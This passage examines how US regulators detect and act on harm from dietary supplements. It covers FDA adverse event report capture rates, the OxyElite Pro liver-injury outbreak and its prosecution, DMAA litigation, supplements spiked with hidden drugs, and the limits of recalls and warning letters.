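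The new reports were still hard to use. The FDA's medical staff judged the link between product and harm to be "certain" in 3 per cent of the 6,307 reports, and had too little information to judge it in 67 per cent. The agency had originally classed 14 per cent as certain, but changed most of those on rechecking its work during GAO's review. A third of the reports lacked the patient's age, and 98 per cent of all reports about women and girls lacked information on whether the patient was pregnant.

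FDA officials told GAO that most reports led to no action because they couldn't establish the cause. GAO tested this by matching names in the mandatory reports against about 4,700 inspections, warnings, recalls and other actions on supplements. Only 61 of the actions, or about 1 per cent, followed a mandatory report about the same firm or product, and 47 of those were inspections. The match is crude, because it leaves out voluntary reports and can't show whether a report prompted the action that followed it. But the overlap would have been much larger if mandatory reports had prompted much of the FDA's work.

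The main exception was Hydroxycut, a popular brand of weight-loss supplement. The FDA received more than 20 reports of liver problems in people who had taken it, and in 2009 it concluded that the products had caused them. It warned consumers, and the manufacturer agreed to a recall. Gathering enough reports took seven years, even though reports are good at exposing liver damage.

### Where "less than one per cent" came from

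Critics of the reporting system often say the FDA hears about less than 1 per cent of the harm supplements cause. The Inspector General's review used the figure, and Mangano repeated it to the Senate. In January 2003 the Los Angeles Times article *A measure of supplements' risk* gave it as the FDA's own estimate.

The figure is an estimate, not a measurement, from a study that the FDA commissioned in 2000. The study reviewed what was known about reporting for drugs and vaccines. Even in countries with well-advertised reporting systems, doctors and patients probably reported no more than 1 per cent of adverse events, except when an event was severe, easy to recognise and clearly due to the product. The study assumed that supplements were much the same, and gave a "best estimate" that the FDA received reports of less than 1 per cent of the serious harm they caused. Later writers often dropped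 the word "serious" and presented the estimate as a fact about all harm from supplements.

The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association, set out this history in 2012, as Nutraceuticals World reported. It correctly complained that the estimate rested on no supplement data and predated mandatory reporting. It also argued that the FDA might receive few reports because supplements do little harm. It said the agency received 4,194 serious reports about supplements from 2007 to 2010, while people took billions of doses. In 2010 alone, the agency received more than 471,000 about drugs and biological medicines.

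That last comparison proves less than the Council wanted. Fish oil is surely safer than chemotherapy, but a small number of reports could result either from safe products or from a system that misses most of the harm. To tell which, we need a count of injuries that doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report them.

### Counting injuries in emergency departments

Researchers at the CDC and the FDA published such a count in 2015. They used a representative sample of 63 American hospitals, where trained staff read the records of every emergency visit from 2004 to 2013. The staff counted a visit only if the treating doctor had explicitly attributed it to a supplement, and they found 3,667 cases. The researchers weighted each case by the number it represented nationally and estimated that supplements caused 23,005 emergency visits a year, 2,154 of which led to hospital stays. Because the sample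 was small, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 18,600 to 27,400 visits and 1,300 to 3,000 hospital stays.

Some of this harm had little to do with whether an ingredient was safe at the recommended dose. About a fifth of the visits were for children who had taken supplements while unsupervised. Among people aged 65 and over, more than a third of visits were for choking or a pill stuck in the throat, and the pill was usually a vitamin or mineral.

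Harm from stimulants, on the other hand, had clearly continued after ephedra was removed from the market. Products for weight loss or energy caused 72 per cent of the visits for palpitations, chest pain or a racing heart, and most of these patients were between 20 and 34. More than 40 per cent of the people who went to hospital because of a weight-loss or energy product had heart symptoms, compared with 23 per cent in an earlier study of prescription stimulants, which carry warnings about these symptoms.

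The estimate is probably too low. It excludes deaths, and doctors can't blame a supplement they don't know about. The Inspector General's review cited a study in which seven out of ten surgery patients who took herbal products didn't tell their doctors, even when asked. Emergency doctors can also wrongly blame a supplement, which would raise the estimate, but probably not by enough to offset the cases they miss.

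Both figures were less than 5 per cent of those for medicines, which supports the industry's view that the risk to each user is small. If 100 million people take supplements, 23,005 visits a year works out to about one for every 4,300 users, and 2,154 hospital stays to about one for every 46,000. Most people would accept a risk of that size for something they thought was good for them.

However, an average risk that includes everyone who takes a daily vitamin is a poor guide to the risk of taking a fat burner. Weight-loss products accounted for a quarter of the visits, excluding those by unsupervised children, but probably far fewer than a quarter of supplement users take them. The researchers couldn't calculate the risk for each type of product because they, too, didn't know how many people took it.

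### Estimating the capture rate

Comparing the number of reports with the hospital study's figure of 23,005 emergency visits a year gives a rough estimate of how much of the harm was reported to the FDA. From 2008 to 2011 the FDA received 6,307 reports, or about 1,577 a year, which is about 7 per cent of the number of visits. From 2004 to 2007 it received an average of 454 voluntary reports a year, or 2 per cent. The 2006 Act therefore seems to have made a large difference, although the FDA was still receiving only one report for every 14 or 15 emergency visits.

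These percentages aren't true capture rates, because the two counts cover different things. The hospital figure is an average for 2004 to 2013 and includes allergic rashes and toddlers sent home the same day, which firms don't have to report. The FDA's count includes deaths, which the hospital study left out, people who never went to an emergency department, and many cases that no doctor had attributed to the supplement. Nobody has matched the two sets of records to see which patients appear in both.

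Hospital stays are a fairer comparison, since firms must report all the ones they hear about. The FDA received 1,836 such reports in four years, or 459 a year, against an estimated 2,154 stays a year. That is about 21 per cent, or between 15 and 34 per cent given the uncertainty in the hospital estimate. On this evidence, "less than 1 per cent" is much too low for harm that puts someone in hospital and that a doctor has connected with a supplement. It could still be about right for all harm, including mild harm and harm that nobody connects with a supplement.

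### How many people must come to harm before one report arrives

A low capture rate also delays the first warning. Suppose that each adverse event independently has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the FDA. The chance that the FDA has received no reports after n events is then 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent when n is 299. So 299 people have to be harmed before there is a 95 per cent chance that the FDA has received even one report. For any capture rate c, the number is the smallest n for which (1 − c)ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

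| Capture rate | Events needed for a 95% chance of at least one report | Events needed to produce 20 reports on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2,000 |
| 7% | 42 | 286 |
| 21% | 13 | 95 |
| 50% | 5 | 40 |

The last column is there because one report is seldom enough to make the FDA act. The agency had more than 20 about Hydroxycut before it acted. At a capture rate of 7 per cent, that many reports would mean nearly 300 people with liver problems.

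Harm from small products is hard to detect through reports. Suppose a supplement has 100,000 users and seriously harms one in 10,000, or about ten people. If 7 per cent of such harms are reported to the FDA, there is only a 52 per cent chance that it hears about any of the ten. If 1 per cent are reported, the chance is about one in ten. These figures assume that reports are independent of one another. In reality, a news story can prompt dozens of people to come forward at once, and a firm that hides one complaint probably hides others. Tens of thousands of supplements are on sale, so many must have few enough users for this problem to matter. The same arithmetic would apply to a law that relied on reports of harm from AI models.

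The table also shows that raising the capture rate from 1 to 7 per cent cuts the number of people harmed before the first report by 86 per cent, even with no review of products before sale.

### Changes since GAO's review

In the first nine months of 2012 the FDA received 2,043 mandatory reports and 420 voluntary ones, almost as many as in all of 2011. The FDA has since fixed some of the problems that GAO found. In 2013 firms had to mail their reports on paper, and FDA staff typed them into the database. Firms can now file them online, according to the FDA's *How to Report a Problem with Dietary Supplements* (2025). Outsiders can also download the raw reports, both mandatory and voluntary, as *A Framework for Developing Intake and Use Guidance for Dietary Supplement Bioactives* describes.

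On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is meant to replace its separate databases for drugs, vaccines, foods and other products. According to RAPS, the agency planned to include supplements by the end of May and to show new reports in real time. In July the FDA still said it "is implementing" the system.

A single public database should help doctors and researchers spot a pattern sooner, especially when a supplement and a medicine cause harm together. But the FDA still won't know how many people take each supplement, and firms will still have to report only the most serious complaints.

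## OxyElite Pro: a liver-injury outbreak traced by doctors

The 2004 ban on ephedra covered only ephedrine alkaloids, so firms selling diet and workout products turned to other stimulants. One was DMAA (1,3-dimethylamylamine), a former nasal decongestant that can raise heart rate and blood pressure. More than 20 supplements contained it, according to *Hepatotoxicity by Dietary Supplements*, a review of liver injuries. USPlabs, a Dallas company, used it in two popular products, Jack3d and OxyElite Pro.

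On 24 April 2012 the FDA sent USPlabs a warning letter about DMAA. It objected that USPlabs had never given it any grounds for expecting DMAA to be safe, as the law required for a new dietary ingredient. The FDA didn't have to prove that DMAA had harmed anyone. From late 2012 USPlabs sold versions of OxyElite Pro with aegeline, a plant compound used in traditional Indian medicine, in place of DMAA. Aegeline was also a new ingredient, and USPlabs didn't notify the FDA about it either. The old version stayed on sale until July 2013, 15 months after the letter, according to *Hepatotoxicity associated with the dietary supplement OxyELITE Pro* (Johnston, Chang and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of the liver injuries that followed in Hawaii.

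### From the first patients to the recall

In May 2013, previously healthy adults began arriving at the Queen's Medical Center in Honolulu with severe hepatitis, or inflammation of the liver. Some had liver failure. Tests for the usual viruses were negative, and the doctors noticed that all the patients had been taking OxyElite Pro.

On 6 September one of the doctors reported six patients to the FDA, and half of them needed a liver transplant. According to *Hepatitis Outbreak Linked to USPlabs Dietary Supplement Shows Limitations of FDA MedWatch* (Long, 2016), she suspected the reformulated product and worried that people could still buy it easily. MedWatch is the FDA's system for reports from doctors and the public. On 9 September the hospital, which by then had seven patients, also told the state health department.

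| Date in 2013 | Step | Days since the doctor's report |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | A Honolulu doctor reports six patients to the FDA | 0 |
| 9 September | The hospital alerts the Hawaii health department | 3 |
| 25 September | The department asks doctors across Hawaii to report similar cases | 19 |
| 27 September | The CDC sends a team to Hawaii | 21 |
| 8 October | Hawaii halts sales, and the FDA and CDC issue national alerts | 32 |
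| 11 October | The FDA warns USPlabs that products with aegeline are unlawful | 35 |
| 6 November | The FDA tells USPlabs that it may order a recall | 61 |
| 9 November | USPlabs recalls the products | 64 |

The investigators counted someone as a case if blood tests showed serious liver damage, doctors had found no other explanation, and the person had taken a weight-loss or muscle-building supplement in the previous 60 days. Within about two weeks of the request to doctors they had 29 cases, which Park, Viray and colleagues (2013) described in *Acute Hepatitis and Liver Failure Following the Use of a Dietary Supplement*. One patient, a 42-year-old woman, had already died. She had been losing about two pounds a day, and kept losing weight after she stopped taking the capsules on 7 September. She couldn't have a transplant because tests showed she also had early breast cancer, and she died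 on 4 October.

The FDA issued its alert during a federal government shutdown, when many of its food centre's staff were off work, as Gaffney (2013) reported in *With Food Safety Division hit by Shutdown, FDA Tries to Confront Outbreak*. The agency still sent its warning letter just three days later, which it could do because the letter, like the one about DMAA, relied on the missing notification.

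The warning letter told USPlabs to stop distributing the products immediately, but it didn't lead to a recall. The FDA then turned to a power it had held only since 2011, which let it order a recall after giving the firm a chance to act voluntarily. Before 2011, it generally had to persuade a firm to recall a product or go to court. The agency reviewed the medical records of 46 patients and found that 27 had taken OxyElite Pro, 17 of them with no other supplement. It concluded that there was a "reasonable probability" of serious harm or death. USPlabs announced a recall three days after receiving the FDA's letter invoking the new power and added another flavour on 19 November, according to Food Safety News' *FDA Exercised FSMA Recall Authority for OxyElite Pro Dietary Supplements*. RAPS reported that this was only the second time the FDA had threatened to use the power.

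By 1 November the Hawaii investigators had received 76 reports, of which 44 met their case definition. Thirty-six of those patients had taken OxyElite Pro. Two had liver transplants, and the woman described above died. The state later found eight more users with hepatitis. A national search found 40 cases outside Hawaii, including 25 users of the product, one of whom had a transplant. *Hepatotoxicity associated with weight loss or sports dietary supplements, including OxyELITE Pro* (Chatham-Stephens, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) gives a combined total of 92 cases and 69 users, with three transplants and one death. A CDC count that the FDA later gave to Congress listed 97 cases and 72 users, with at least three transplants and one death.

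### Why the doctors noticed

The ephedra ban came more than ten years after the first reports. The Honolulu doctors had a pattern that was easier to spot. Sudden liver failure is so unusual in a healthy 30-year-old that a doctor will look hard for the cause. Hawaii also has only one liver transplant centre, so the same few specialists saw the worst cases from every island. And OxyElite Pro was popular enough for its name to keep coming up. It made up 43 per cent of the weight-loss supplements sold by the state's retail chains between January and September 2013.

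If those seven patients had gone to seven hospitals, each hospital would have had one puzzling case. The 40 cases outside Hawaii were scattered much like this, across 23 states and two overseas military bases, and California was the only state with more than three. Investigators connected those cases only after the Honolulu doctors raised the alarm.

Even in Hawaii, about four months passed between the first of the seven patients and the first report about them. Johnston and colleagues note that the early symptoms of hepatitis include loss of appetite, which someone on a diet pill may take as a sign that it is working. They also checked 28 patients' records from before the state's request for cases. Doctors had already written in 16 of these that they suspected a supplement, and eight of the 16 named OxyElite Pro, but writing it in a patient's file didn't warn anyone else.

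### What the reporting system contributed

Pieter Cohen, a Harvard doctor who has criticised supplement regulation for years, wrote in 2014 that the FDA did not learn of the Hawaii cases until mid-September. His date is slightly late, because Long found the 6 September report from Honolulu in the agency's records. Long also found a report dated 24 March about a man who had needed an emergency liver transplant after taking OxyElite Pro. The doctor who sent it had found no other cause. The March report reached the FDA 166 days before the one from Honolulu.

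The March report wasn't enough to justify ending sales, since it described one patient and didn't settle whether he had taken the old formula or the new one. But it warranted a phone call, because it was specific, involved a severe injury and came from a doctor who had looked for other explanations. A search for similar patients that spring might have found the first Hawaiian cases as they arrived.

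Adverse event reports were more useful for measuring the outbreak than for discovering it. According to *The Role of Adverse Event Reporting in the FDA Response* (Klontz, DeBeck and colleagues, 2015), the FDA received 114 reports about OxyElite Pro from February 2012 to February 2014, and 55 of them described liver disease with no other known cause. FDA officials acknowledged a long delay between people falling ill and anyone reporting it.

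The national search allows a rough comparison of methods. Of the 40 cases outside Hawaii, MedWatch supplied seven, poison centres seven and the military 21. Military staff searched medical records for people with a hepatitis diagnosis and the right blood results, excluded those with a known cause, and asked the rest what they had been taking. The comparison somewhat favours the military, because its search covered users of any weight-loss or muscle-building supplement, while the other two covered only OxyElite Pro. But the military's method can find a case even if neither the patient nor the doctor suspected a supplement.

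### Did aegeline cause the injuries?

There are two disputes here, one about whether OxyElite Pro caused the injuries and another about whether aegeline was the ingredient responsible.

The evidence against OxyElite Pro is fairly strong. If it had been harmless, its share of the cases should have been close to its share of the market, or about 19 of the 44 patients in Hawaii, but 36 of them had used it. The state had told the public about its investigation, and doctors may have been quicker to report patients who used the suspect brand, but that would have to explain a very large difference. No other supplement or medicine turned up in more than a few patients. Of the 12 patients who had liver biopsies, eight had damage of the kind that drugs and poisons cause.

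One patient also unintentionally tested the product on herself by stopping it and then starting again. The 28-year-old woman went to her doctor with jaundice in June 2013. Her level of an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells was 1,420 units, compared with a normal level of around 40. She went on taking OxyElite Pro for another month, stopped, and felt better. She started again in September and was soon back in an emergency department. By 10 October she was in hospital with the enzyme at 1,494.

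Teschke and Eickhoff are the main critics of this account. In *The Honolulu Liver Disease Cluster at the Medical Center* (2016), they re-examined the hospital's cases and concluded that the patients did not all have the same illness. They argued that some had viral hepatitis, others had liver damage from painkillers, and one explanation for the cluster was that the hospital had stopped looking for other causes once it suspected OxyElite Pro. They also accused its doctors of raising the scores that rate how likely a product is to have caused an injury, and criticized the lack of a control group.

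The complaint about a control group is fair, since state health departments had completed a study with one within weeks for L-tryptophan. Other parts of the critique have some support too. The state's investigators excluded hepatitis A, B and C but left tests for rarer causes to each doctor, and 22 of the 36 users had also taken another supplement. But a mixture of unrelated illnesses wouldn't explain why so many of the patients had chosen the same brand. Teschke and Eickhoff also argued that no large liver centre on the mainland had published a similar group of cases, but military doctors in southern California had published one in 2014, with seven patients, two of whom needed transplants.

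The concentration of cases in Hawaii remains a puzzle. The state has less than half of one per cent of the US population but had more than half of the cases. At Hawaii's rate, the rest of the country would have had nearly 10,000 users with hepatitis, and doctors are very unlikely to have missed that many people with jaundice. A bad batch doesn't explain the difference, because the same lots were on sale in other states. People in Hawaii may have used the product more heavily, or some people may be genetically susceptible. Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders made up 14 of the 35 patients outside Hawaii whose race investigators knew, far above their share of the population. That fits a genetic explanation, but over half of the cases outside Hawaii came from the military, so those patients weren't a typical sample.

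The case against aegeline is weaker. The illnesses became more common as the new versions replaced the old one, and 83 per cent of the users in Hawaii had taken at least one of the new versions. But USPlabs had made other changes at the same time. The new capsules also contained norcoclaurine, another stimulant, and an extract of day lily flowers, and they had about a third more caffeine. The seven service members had taken a version labelled as containing DMAA, and six of the eight patients in the hospital's published series had used the old formula for months. FDA chemists tested 18 samples from Hawaiian patients, found what USPlabs said was in them, and detected none of the liver poisons they looked for. *Scientific and Regulatory Perspectives in Herbal and Dietary Supplement Associated Hepatotoxicity*, a later review, recorded the regulators' concern about aegeline and Teschke's objections.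 Fontana, a liver specialist, said in Michigan Medicine's *Why Herbal and Dietary Supplements Cause Some Doctors Concern* that nobody had been able to identify the ingredient responsible.

So OxyElite Pro probably caused most of the injuries among its users, but whether aegeline was the reason is an open question. The CDC reported no new cases after the recall took effect, as one would expect if the product was the cause, though the national search for cases ended less than four weeks later. As with L-tryptophan, the authorities stopped the harm without knowing what in the product caused it.

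A safety trial before sale might not have caught the problem. Hawaii's retail chains sold about 27,000 units of OxyElite Pro in nine months, and 44 users developed hepatitis, or roughly one for every 600 units. This ratio isn't the risk per person, because many people bought more than one unit and some bought theirs elsewhere. But if the risk was near one in 600, a trial with 200 people would most likely have had no cases of hepatitis, although routine blood tests might have picked up milder liver damage.

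### The criminal case

In 2015 a grand jury indicted USPlabs, its contract manufacturer S.K. Laboratories and executives of both firms on charges including conspiracy and fraud, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Execs of once-thriving supplements brand USPlabs sentenced to prison*. USPlabs' chief executive, Jacobo Geissler, and president, Jonathan Doyle, fought the charges for years before pleading guilty in 2019 to conspiring to sell misbranded food. They admitted importing ingredients under false labels to avoid attention from regulators. The Department of Justice announced that five people and two companies pleaded guilty in all.

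Geissler received 60 months in prison and Doyle 24. Two others connected with USPlabs received 18 and 15 months, and the company forfeited $4.7 million, as People Newspapers' *Former Executive Sentenced in Dietary Supplement Scheme* reported. The last defendant sentenced was Sitesh Patel, the former vice president of S.K. Laboratories, who received 41 months on 19 February 2021. S.K. Laboratories had to forfeit $6 million.

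These penalties are heavy by the standards of supplement law, and they may well have frightened other firms. But they came more than seven years after the recall. The guilty pleas were about false labels and didn't settle whether aegeline, or OxyElite Pro, had damaged anyone's liver.

### DMAA and its replacements

Meanwhile the FDA was still fighting over DMAA. Sellers argued that it occurs naturally in geraniums, which would have made it a lawful plant ingredient. Laboratories disagreed about whether the plant contains traces of it, but the DMAA in supplements was synthetic. In 2013 the government seized DMAA products from Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, a Georgia company, which contested the seizure. A federal judge ruled for the government in 2017, and the Eleventh Circuit appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019. The courts held that DMAA didn't count as a plant ingredient and that experts didn't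 generally recognise it as safe, so it was an unapproved food additive. As with L-tryptophan, the FDA didn't have to prove that the substance had hurt anyone.

By then some firms had moved on to DMBA, a close chemical relative of DMAA. In 2019, around the time of the USPlabs pleas, a grand jury indicted Blackstone Labs and others over products that contained it. Cohen welcomed both cases but said in Citeline's *DoJ Prosecutions* that he wasn't sure they would "change the overall environment".

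His doubt was reasonable, because a ban on one ingredient doesn't cover the ingredient that replaces it. The ephedra rule had taken years, but the FDA couldn't use it against DMAA, another stimulant that raises blood pressure, and had to build a new legal case. USPlabs had a new formula on sale only about eight months after the DMAA letter.

The replacement may also be less well understood than the ingredient it replaces. Ephedra had been through dozens of trials, whereas USPlabs had given the FDA no safety evidence on aegeline. A replacement can turn out to be safer, and leaving ephedra on sale would have harmed people too. But a regulator that removes ingredients one at a time can't assume that removing one ends the danger.

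Sometimes the ingredient itself stays on the market. On 6 October 2026, more than 14 years after the FDA's letter to USPlabs, a Texas firm recalled one lot of a workout powder called RAPTURE because FDA tests had found DMAA in it. FDA's *Leader Formulas, LLC. Issues Voluntary Nationwide Recall of RAPTURE Preworkout* (2026) warned of raised blood pressure and heart attacks. Kaplan's *Pre-workout powder recalled nationwide for illegal substance* (2026) reports that the firm had distributed the powder to shops across the country and online from January 2025 to May 2026. Many buyers had therefore probably finished their tubs before the recall.

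## Supplements containing hidden drugs, and the limits of enforcement

Some products sold as herbal supplements contain the drug in Viagra, which sellers can't argue comes from a plant, as they could with DMAA and geraniums. The label doesn't mention the drug, and the seller often calls the product "all natural". Most supplements with hidden drugs are sold for sexual function, weight loss or muscle building, where customers hope for a quick effect that herbs seldom have.

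A supplement that contains a hidden prescription drug is legally an unapproved drug, whatever its label says. A laboratory test showing the drug is enough, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that the product hurt anyone or that its risk is unreasonable. The agency therefore mostly avoids the legal problem that delayed the ephedra ban, but it still has to find the products and get them off the market.

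Reports of harm are unlikely to help regulators much in finding supplements that contain hidden drugs. Sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra, can lower blood pressure dangerously in men who take nitrates for heart disease. Doctors warn these men not to use it, and *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* (Tucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) points out that they may turn to a natural product instead. If that product secretly contains sildenafil and the man collapses, his doctor has little reason to suspect the drug, because neither of them knows he has taken it.

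### What the FDA found from 2007 to 2016

Tucker and colleagues, who worked for California's health department, reviewed the FDA's public database of tainted supplements for those ten years. They counted warnings about the same product as one entry if they were issued less than six months apart. That left 776 entries for 746 different products. In 98 per cent of the entries, the label didn't declare the drug.

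| Sold for | Entries | Most common drug |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual enhancement | 353 | Sildenafil or a close chemical relative, in 81% |
| Weight loss | 317 | Sibutramine, an appetite suppressant, in 85% |
| Muscle building | 92 | Synthetic steroids or similar substances, in 89% |
| Other uses, mainly joint and muscle pain | 14 | Diclofenac, a prescription painkiller, in 50% |

A fifth of the entries involved more than one drug, and two products contained six drugs each. Six weight-loss products combined sibutramine, which can raise blood pressure, with sildenafil, which lowers it. Sibutramine left the US market in 2010 because of its risks to the heart. Two other weight-loss products contained ephedrine, six and eight years after the ephedra ban.

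These figures don't measure how common the practice is, because the FDA tests only some of the products on sale. The year with the most entries, 2009, had 173, but 99 of them came from two recalls. A study that bought and tested sports supplements, *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties*, found ingredients prohibited by the FDA in 12 per cent of them. Its sample was small and covered only products that listed one of five plant ingredients, so we can't apply the figure to supplements in general. It would surely be much lower for multivitamins.

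Firms voluntarily recalled the product in 360 of the 776 cases. The FDA only published a notice telling people not to use it in another 342, and such notices made up over 80 per cent of cases in 2015 and 2016. In a commentary on the study, Pieter Cohen, a Harvard critic of supplement regulation, compared this record to a dereliction of duty. According to RAPS (2018), he argued that the agency had stronger tools, including mandatory recalls and seizures.

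Cohen's complaint is fair for the products whose makers the FDA could identify. But from 2012 to 2016 the warnings named no company for 306 of 443 products. About a third of the products reported from 2014 to 2016 were found in international mail, and inspectors bought a larger share online. If the FDA can't find a seller, it can't negotiate a recall or take the seller to court, so a public notice may have been all it could manage. Some customers won't see the notice, and a few may want the pill because the notice says it contains Viagra.

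The FDA found hidden drugs in 28 products more than once, and for 19 of them, the second or third test found a drug that earlier tests had not. The agency may never have retested the other 718, so some of them could have stayed on the market.

### After a recall or a warning letter

In *Presence of Banned Drugs in Dietary Supplements Following FDA Recalls* (2014), Cohen and colleagues tried to buy 274 supplements that firms had recalled between 2009 and 2012. They found 27 still on sale at least six months after the recall and tested them. Eighteen contained a banned drug, and in 17 of those it was the same drug that the FDA had found.

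The two-thirds figure covers only products that were still on sale. The 18 products are about 7 per cent of all 274 recalled. The recalls may have worked for most of the others, although some could have come back under new names, which this method would miss.

*Recalls, Availability, and Content of Dietary Supplements Following FDA Warning Letters* (2022), a later study by the same group, examined 31 products that the FDA had warned firms about because of the stimulants BMPEA, methylsynephrine and octodrine (also called DMHA). Only one had been recalled. Nine were still for sale online an average of six years after the letters, and four of those nine listed a prohibited ingredient on the label, according to Medical Xpress' *Supplement manufacturers often ignore FDA warning letters* (2022).

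Twenty-two of the products were no longer sold, but it's hard to credit the letters, because many supplements leave the market within six years anyway. The four labels reflect worse on the FDA than the overall count does, because anyone at the agency could have found these products by reading the seller's website, without the laboratory testing needed to detect hidden sildenafil.

Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* notes that FDA warning letters routinely tell firms that continued sales "could result in enforcement action by FDA without further notice". If the agency seldom follows through, firms learn to ignore the threat. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the trade association that had defended the industry over adverse event reports, agreed with Cohen. Its general counsel said in SupplySide Supplement Journal that "bad actors" don't see letters alone as enough of a threat. The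 journal also noted that the FDA had repeated warnings about the same ingredients when it could have seized the products. A second trade group, the Natural Products Association, also blamed the FDA's performance, according to WholeFoods Magazine.

The law may be less clear for newer stimulants than for Viagra. In NutraIngredients' *Study finds supplements with dodgy ingredients still for sale years after warning* (2022), the Council argued that some illicit substances might be neither supplements nor drugs under current law, and supported giving the FDA new authority over them. New authority might help, but a gap in the law wouldn't explain why the FDA took so little action under the authority it had already claimed in its letters.

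HBW Insight's *Sales Of Drug-Spiked Supplements After Warnings Show Stronger US Regulation Needed* quotes a simple remedy proposed by Cohen and colleagues. The FDA would test products that stay on sale after a warning letter and order a recall if they still contained prohibited drugs. Testing 31 products wouldn't cost much, but acting on the results would cost more, depending on which enforcement tool the agency uses.

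### What each tool requires

| Tool | What the FDA needs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Evidence of a violation | The FDA tells the firm to fix the problem, but the letter doesn't compel it to |
| Voluntary recall | The firm's agreement | The firm takes the product back |
| Mandatory recall | A reasonable probability that the product is unlawful and will cause serious harm or death, and a firm that has declined to act voluntarily | The FDA orders the firm to recall it |
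| Seizure | A court case against the goods, with proof of the violation if the owner contests it | The government takes the stock named in the case |
| Injunction | A court order against the firm, with proof that violations are likely to continue | The firm must stop making or selling the products |

The FDA can also refuse imports, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges, as they did against USPlabs.

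Congress gave FDA the power to order uncooperative firms to recall food, a category that includes supplements. But a capsule containing Viagra is legally a drug, and FDA's *Drug Recalls* defines a recall as "a voluntary action taken by a company". A firm might therefore contest an order to recall a spiked supplement by arguing that the product is a drug, even though the firm sold it as a food.

In 2026, a California company refused an FDA request to recall one of its supplements. The FDA had bought and tested two of the company's products, both called Addall and sold for focus and energy online and in gas stations and convenience stores. One was a drink containing phenibut, a potentially addictive substance that supplements can't lawfully contain. The other was a capsule containing DMHA, one of the stimulants in Cohen's study of warning letters. Both also contained an undeclared stimulant.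 On 6 January, the FDA asked the company to recall both products. The company recalled only the drink, and on 3 April, 87 days after the request, the FDA (2026) warned the public about both.

An injunction takes longer to get but can cover far more products. In March 2012 the government obtained one against ATF Fitness, a manufacturer that had broken the new manufacturing standards and failed to report serious adverse events. It was the first time the FDA had taken a large manufacturer to court over those standards. The case took nearly a year, but the order stopped the firm from making or distributing more than 400 products, according to GAO. Sending a letter about each product would have been slower and less certain to work.

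### Inspectors and money

The FDA inspected 120 supplement firms in 2008, 295 in 2011 and 410 in the first nine months of 2012. The number rose because of the new manufacturing standards and because the agency had used larger budgets in 2008 and 2009 to hire more investigators. New investigators need one to two years of training, so more money doesn't lead to more inspections straight away.

GAO calculated that the 410 inspections covered at least 18 per cent of the firms on the FDA's list. At that pace, an inspector would visit each firm about once every four years, which is decent coverage for a food business. In 2011 inspectors found problems at 73 per cent of the firms they visited, up from 51 per cent in 2008, mostly because they now had manufacturing standards to check against.

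Inspections do much less about hidden drugs, because the worst offenders may not be registered with the FDA, and inspecting every registered factory would still miss them. The law requires supplement firms to register, but when the health department's inspector general checked 79 companies in 2012, 22 of them hadn't. An FDA official told GAO that firms that deliberately add drugs probably ignore the reporting rules as well.

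Border checks could catch some of that powder and some finished pills. About 547,000 supplement shipments entered the United States from 2008 to 2011. In the years just before that, the FDA examined or sampled only 3 to 5 per cent of such shipments.

The FDA's spending on all supplement work, from research to inspections, rose from $14.6 million in 2009 to a projected $18.9 million in 2012. The 2012 figure works out to about $340 for each of the estimated 55,000 products on sale. The FDA doesn't need to examine every brand of vitamin C and could do more with the money by choosing its targets carefully, but that is difficult when firms don't have to tell the agency what they sell.

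Money doesn't excuse everything, however. Ordering a recall of four products with prohibited stimulants on their labels was surely affordable.

### biQ-FEL

On 27 May 2026 the FDA warned people not to buy biQ-FEL, a liquid promoted for sexual enhancement. The agency's laboratory had found unlisted sildenafil and tadalafil (the active ingredient in Cialis) in it. In *biQ-FEL may be harmful due to hidden drug ingredients* (2026), the FDA named walmart.com among the websites selling the product and acknowledged that it can't test every supplement that might contain a hidden drug.

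A&P Creations, of Clermont, Florida, announced a recall of certain lots of biQ-FEL 110 days later, on 14 September (FDA, *A&P Creations LLC Issues Nationwide Recall of biQ-FEL*, 2026). The next day FDA published the firm's recall of a second product, X10, which contained the same two drugs. *Two sexual enhancement supplements sold at Walmart and Amazon recalled* (Miller, 2026) covered both recalls.

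The FDA had enough evidence for a public warning in May without having to wait for anyone to be harmed. In that respect, monitoring after sale worked fairly well. But the recall was slow, which matters to people who already had a bottle at home and hadn't seen the warning.

biQ-FEL reached customers through large retailers, and it wasn't the first such product to do so. *Male Enhancement Supplement Sold on Amazon and Walmart Recalled* (2025) described another firm's February 2025 recall of Vitafer-L Gold, a similar liquid containing hidden tadalafil. Online marketplaces let small sellers reach the whole country without persuading a shop to stock their product. They also record who bought what, so they could email every customer about a recall, which a gas station can't do.

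### Yellow oleander

People take tejocote root, the root of the Mexican hawthorn, to lose weight. In September 2023 the CDC reported that several products labelled as tejocote contained yellow oleander, a poisonous plant that can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill. The FDA began testing similar products and issued its first warning on 4 January 2024, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA flags more supplements adulterated with toxic yellow oleander* (2025).

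By March 2024 the agency had received adverse event reports about the listed products and was worried that toxic ones were still on sale. It added more products to its warning in April, September and December 2024, November 2025, and March and August 2026. Two of the three products added in August 2026 also contained hidden drugs. Food Safety News' *FDA issues public warning about more products containing toxic yellow oleander* (2026) put the total at 33.

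Supplements containing hidden drugs were still on sale after two and a half years of warnings. The longer list doesn't mean that the problem was growing, because the FDA kept buying and testing more products.

The FDA's table of these products also records whether the sellers recalled them. As of 12 August 2026 it had 25 entries, a few covering several products. Ten had led to a recall. In nine cases the agency couldn't reach the seller or got no reply, and in six the seller had refused a recall or not committed to one. Amazon itself was the seller in one of the refusals, which covered four products. It removed the listings, which stopped new sales on the site, but without a recall nobody had to ask customers to return or discard what they had.

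Even a recall didn't always solve the problem. *Recalls & Warnings* records that Global Mix, a New York firm, recalled tejocote products in April 2024, including some under the Niwali brand. On 21 September 2026 it recalled Niwali capsules and pieces, again because of yellow oleander, according to FDA's *Global Mix Inc. Recalls Niwali Tejocote Capsules and Niwali Tejocote Pieces* (2026).

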